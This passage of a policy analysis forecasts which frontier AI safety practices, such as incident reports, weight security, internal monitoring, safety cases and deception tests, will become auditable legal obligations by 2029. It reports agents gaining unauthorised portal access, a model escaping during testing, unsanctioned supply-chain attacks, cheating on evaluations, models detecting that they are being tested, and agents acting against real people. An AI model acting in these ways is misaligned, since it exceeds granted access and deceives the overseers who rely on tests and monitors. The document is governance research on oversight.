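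The main danger is that the first auditors and their clients will settle the audit criteria between them. That would repeat the pattern Lauren Edelman found in employment law, where courts came to defer to employers' own procedures. Illinois offers one protection by requiring each report to describe the auditor's method and the developer to publish a copy. Unless developers redact the method too heavily, outsiders will be able to compare the early audits before one approach becomes customary.

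## Which AI safety practices are likely to become auditable obligations

The first auditors of frontier AI developers will have few written criteria to work from, though lawmakers may supply more over the next few years. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues assessed how specific such requirements should be for each of nine practices in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). For each practice, they considered how well the risk is understood, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much companies need certainty, and how far companies' interests differ from the public's. They also considered who knew enough to fill in the details and could revise them quickly.

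Most of this was advice, and the closest it came to a prediction was that regulation should "likely become more rule-based" over time. But California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on many of the same subjects, so the advice on six of the nine practices can serve as a forecast.

| Practice | Advice in 2024 | State frontier laws enacted by December 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards | Abstract, but at least as specific as the Seoul commitments | Ten subjects to cover; companies set the thresholds | Mostly |
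| Dangerous-capability tests | Abstract, even in technical standards | Companies choose the tests and summarise the results | Yes |
| Model reports and information-sharing | Quite specific | Fixed deadlines, little on contents | Half |
| Security of model weights | In the middle | One of the ten subjects, with no list of controls | Softer than advised |
| A channel for outsiders to report flaws | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws | Not among the ten subjects | Softer than advised |
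| Marks on AI-generated content | Rather specific | Not among the ten subjects | Softer than advised |

Lawmakers wrote vague requirements both where Schuett and colleagues recommended them and where the recommendation was for specific ones. Predicting vague laws on every subject would have been more accurate than using the recommendations as predictions.

The match in the first row is incomplete because the state laws do not include the Seoul promise to stop work on a model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds.

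Between 2024 and 2026, the duties gained penalties and, in Illinois, an independent auditor, but the acts they require stayed general. Schuett and colleagues also wanted regulators to watch closely how companies apply broad principles, because they thought officials were better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The EU's AI Office can do this, but nobody in the American states has the job of deciding whether a company's framework is good enough.

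### Bills and lists that could add the detail

Three of the six conditions for hardening depend mainly on the practice itself: whether different assessors can check the artifact the same way, whether leading companies already produce it, and whether enough similar cases will come up. The other three depend on the law, and the candidate practices differ a good deal on them.

| Vehicle | Status in early December 2026 | What somebody could refuse | Date |
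|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Revised House bill | Release of a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding safety standards | None until it passes |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Senate bill | Release of any advanced model without approval | None until it passes |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Release of a dangerous model; the government could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures 18 months after passage |
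| Australian AI Standards | Announced; no bill yet | Not settled; a regulator could impose penalties | Bill expected in early 2027 |
| UK list of technical practices | Published in October 2026 | Nothing | None |

The American entries come from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and SAFE AI would also place government evaluators inside companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas an earlier draft in June by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

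One of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee would require incident reports and outside audits. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Lobbying on the bills centres on who may block a model's release. On 16 September a coalition that included ARI (2026) asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. OpenAI has proposed weaker oversight. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its June blueprint, backs yearly audits, security requirements for model weights and compulsory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within NIST, would evaluate the models, but it could only recommend changes, not block a release. If CAISI missed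 its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. In an FDA review, by contrast, the reviewer's questions stop the clock.

OpenAI also wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. OpenAI's blueprint allows more outside checking than the law now requires, but it does not grant the power to refuse, which backed every binding requirement in the older frameworks.

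Australia has moved faster from incident to promised law than the United States did after the WannaCry attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. By 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and announced six duties for developers of the most sophisticated models. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists them:

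- protect models with security controls, both while building them and after release
- look for serious risks and manage them
- let independent evaluators assess their models
- tell the government quickly about significant incidents
- publish a framework that covers safety and security
- revise their practices when standards change

The government has not yet decided which companies the law will cover or how large the penalties will be. Independent evaluation matters most, because Illinois requires an audit but does not explicitly give the auditor the right to test a model.

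Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has started with voluntary guidance. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices and controls it considers most urgent, many of them for risks that now arise while companies are still developing a model. AISI hopes this work could later inform formal standards, but says it does not want to mandate anything. The British security code also began as practical advice, and testable requirements followed three years later. The same interval would put a testable AI standard at about 2029, though the security code had the support of a national standards body from the start.

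California has begun work on criteria for AI auditors. It passed two measures this year, described in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. One requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for AI auditors. The other creates a registry and bars unregistered firms from selling AI audits. Virginia ordered a study of licensing. The Coalition campaigns for such laws, but its account of their contents is specific enough to check.

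### Eight practices and their chances by the end of 2029

In these forecasts, an auditable obligation is a duty in force to keep or produce a particular artifact that an outsider has a right to check. The duty must be mandatory for companies within its scope and apply somewhere in the US, the EU, the UK or Australia. The EU's Code of Practice does not count because signing it is voluntary. The probabilities are based on judgement rather than a formula.

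| Practice | Likely artifact | Who could check it | Duty in force by 31 December 2029 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Report with the agent's activity logs | Government agency | Report serious unauthorised actions by a model even if nobody suffers harm | 85% |
| Model and system reports | Report with a fixed list of entries | Regulator or auditor | Fill in entries that a regulator has prescribed | 70% |
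| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test record, with conditions and transcripts | Government testers or evaluators with model access | Let outsiders test the most capable models as a matter of routine | 65% |
| The same | Score on a named test | Anybody with the score | Pass a particular test at a mark set in law | 10% |
| Security of model weights | Access logs and an assessor's report | Security assessors | Pass an outside assessment against a named list of controls | 60% |
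| Misuse safeguards | Results of attempts to defeat them | Hired or government attackers | Have outsiders test whether the safeguards work | 45% |
| Monitoring of models inside the company | Alerts, responses and tests of the monitors | Evaluators stationed inside | Let outsiders check how the company monitors its own agents | 50% |
| Safety cases | Written argument with its evidence | Regulator with technical staff | Submit one before training or release, to an official who can reject it | 20% |
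| Tests for deception or misalignment | Test results and transcripts | Government testers or specialist evaluators | Run such tests and have outsiders check the results | 35% |

A forecast counts as wrong if it gives a duty more than a 50% chance and the duty is not in place by the stated date, or if it gives less than 50% and the duty is in place by then.

Incident reporting meets more of the conditions than any other practice on the list. California and the EU already require it, New York and Illinois will from January 2027, and developers already log what their agents do. Its weak point is the definition of an incident. In California's view, its definition did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a better definition. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines a control incident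 as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The Hugging Face break-in would seem to fit this definition, which does not require proof of deception, injury or a higher risk of catastrophe.

The agencies' ten practices, which include notifying the government, are voluntary. Lawmakers could copy the definition, as Congress relied on an existing format when it required software bills of materials. OpenAI's June blueprint, by contrast, covered only incidents involving deployed models, so it would have left out an unreleased model that escaped during testing. This forecast will have been wrong if every law in 2029 still depends on harm or proven deception. An early sign of that would be an Australian bill that defines a "significant" incident by the damage done.

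Developers already publish model reports with each release, and California requires them. But there is no prescribed list of what the reports must include, such as the version tested, the tools and computing power the testers allowed, the number of attempts, and how they counted refusals. AISI has shown that raising the usual cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, so a score is hard to interpret without the cap. New York's new office could prescribe such a list without new legislation. If the office's first rules leave the contents to companies, the 70% estimate will look much too high.

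The two forecasts about dangerous-capability evaluations differ because it is much easier to write a rule that lets outsiders test a model than one that sets a pass mark. Australia has promised independent evaluation, all three American proposals include an evaluation regime, and even OpenAI accepts compulsory federal testing. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want assurance that a model has been safety-tested before they allow its release. There is also some agreement on method. In July an international network of ten government institutes finished its first guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

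A fixed pass mark would need agreement on what score is dangerous. One American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies define hazard levels within six months and attach safeguards to each, as the government's biosafety levels do for laboratories. Schuett and colleagues noted that Anthropic had already based its own safety levels on those biosafety levels. Even with official levels, the tests used to assign models to them would keep changing. The 65% forecast fails if companies still decide in 2029 which outsiders may test their models. The 10% forecast fails if any of these governments writes a named test and a score into law.

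Weight security is the AI safety practice most like those in the older frameworks. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes conventional security controls as the foundation, with new ones added for AI. An assessor could choose a date, ask which accounts were able to copy the weights that day, and compare them with the approvals on file. Firms already do this kind of check for defence contractors and card processors. However, the laws don't list specific controls, and experts are less sure which defences work against attacks specific to AI. Ordinary assessors may also be unable to judge whether a company's defences would stop a foreign intelligence service. The forecast that weight security will become an auditable obligation will have been wrong if laws in 2029 still require a company only to describe how it protects its weights.

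For misuse safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons, the useful evidence is a record of attempts to get past them. A duty to test them would probably resemble the card industry's yearly penetration test, which requires a documented method and repairs but sets no passing score. Several developers already commission such tests. But in February AISI reported an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. A clean test result might therefore mean little two months later. The White House accord calls for outside auditors to assess whether controls work, but it has no legal force. If a law made this commitment mandatory, the 45% estimate would have been too low.

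Monitoring inside companies has quickly become a higher priority because developers now use their own models as agents in research. California requires confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. OpenAI applies its compliance framework to internal use only where a model might get around oversight. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the Oxford research institute GovAI, recommends that independent evaluators with employee-like access examine how companies monitor their agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. The evaluators would work continuously and report at least every quarter, whereas the Illinois audit is annual.

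An evaluator can also test a monitor directly by planting a forbidden action and timing how long the alarm takes. AISI's staff have already tried to defeat the internal monitors of several frontier companies. However, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that nobody understands their limits well, and that some could become less useful as AI develops. The 50% estimate takes both points into account. It would be too high if evaluators still need an invitation to work inside companies in 2029.

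Safety cases need more explanation, because they combine the other artifacts. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe one as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in aviation and nuclear power already write them. A case for letting a developer's staff use a new model as a coding agent might run like this:

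1. **The claim.** The chance that the agent gets out of the company's network and does serious damage is acceptably low.
2. **The argument.** Either the agent cannot get out, or the company would notice and stop it in time.
3. **The evidence.** Testers failed to make the agent escape from a sealed copy of the network. In 50 planted escape attempts, the monitors raised an alarm each time within two minutes.
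4. **The assumptions.** The agent tried as hard in the tests as it would in use, and the real network matches the copy.
5. **The verdict.** A reviewer accepts the case, or names the step that fails.

The fourth step is the hardest to check. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still described the debate about safety cases for AI as being at an early stage. Companies may well write such documents voluntarily by 2029, but the forecast is only 20% because the duty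 also needs an official who can reject the argument and staff who can find its flaws. If the forecast fails, it will most likely be because MONITOR's approval scheme requires applicants to submit a structured argument.

Tests for deception and misalignment check whether a model misleads its users or pursues something its developer did not intend, so testers need a statement of what the developer intended. Some developers now publish one, called a model specification. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance on writing them and notes eight open problems. The tests can produce useful comparisons between models. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, the code that other programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But a good result is weak evidence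 if the model can tell that it is being tested. A law that required these tests by name would show that the 35% estimate was too low. Such a requirement would most likely start with GovAI's proposal to include alignment in outside assessments.

These forecasts depend on one another because the SAFE AI Act or a strong Australian law could introduce four or five duties at once, and a single weak federal law could remove several.

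### Reasons the comparison with older standards may fail

The first objection is that there are few companies to regulate. METR counted twelve with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), although twenty had by then joined the Seoul commitments. With so few, Kaplow's reasoning favours judging cases individually over writing detailed rules. There may also never be enough work to support a competitive market of assessors like the one in the payment card industry. The objection applies most to prescribed report formats and named lists of controls. It hardly affects safety cases or resident evaluators, because a regulator can read twelve long documents, and American bank supervisors already assign permanent teams to a small number of large banks.

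Tests also become outdated within months, which is the best argument against fixed tests for capabilities, safeguards and deception. METR reported in November 2026 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls its account of industry practice a snapshot. In August, OpenAI said its safety rulebook was out of date and being rewritten, and it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in the meantime, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

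The payment card industry faced a milder form of the problem when the ciphers named in its standard became obsolete, and it switched to requiring "strong cryptography". An equivalent rule for AI safety would require a company to record how it tested, under what conditions and why it thought the method adequate, and to let somebody repeat the work. The rule could still apply after any particular test became outdated. It would give an auditor less certainty than a numerical requirement, and the auditor would need to know current testing methods.

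Unlike a server, a model might behave better because an assessor is watching it, a problem no older framework had to deal with. In July AISI reported cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, and in April an agent inside one of its sealed test environments worked out the organisation's name and the identity of a human operator. The problem undermines deception tests most, followed by safety cases that rest on them. It affects model-weight security and incident reports much less, because the main evidence there concerns people, accounts and outside victims, although agents that can alter logs weaken even that evidence.

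A full description of how a company protects its weights or monitors its agents would help an attacker, so the public will see little of it. The FDA handles confidential files every day, which suggests that officials could check these practices even if outsiders could not. Most American states, however, have no staff with the clearance or skill to do this, so confidential reports to them would be of little use. Outside testing also has dangers. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk tests, then tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October the institute could resume most of its work.

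Federal override is the most likely reason the forecasts in the table would be wrong. Most of the binding American duties are in state laws, and the largest developers want a single national law. If Congress passed OpenAI's version, yearly audits would still be required, but states could no longer go further. There is perhaps a 20% chance that Congress will override the state frontier laws by the end of 2029 without replacing most of their duties. Even then, several of the forecasts could hold because of rules in Australia and the EU, since a company that must produce a record for one government already has it for the others.

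### Where the document could replace the practice

Some audit evidence is a by-product of the work. A system generates an access log as people open files, and a company that stopped controlling access would have trouble producing a convincing one. Other evidence is produced only for someone to read, and it can differ from what the company actually does.

Safety frameworks have already begun to divide in this way. OpenAI keeps its Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, separate from its Preparedness Framework. If outsiders scrutinize only the legal team's document, the company has a reason to focus on its wording and may let the safety team's document fall behind.

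Internal monitoring could also become a formality if a law required companies to report how many alerts staff had reviewed. Before its 2013 data breach, Target's staff reviewed hundreds of alerts a day and ignored the important ones. A record of planted test attempts and how long the company took to catch them would be harder to complete without doing the monitoring.

Safety cases carry the greatest risk, because the developer is arguing for a conclusion it already wants. Its staff may stop looking for problems once the argument reads well. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to state in advance which results would overturn the case, and by paying an outside team to look for them. If nobody has the time or access to challenge the argument, a law that requires a safety case will mostly produce paperwork.
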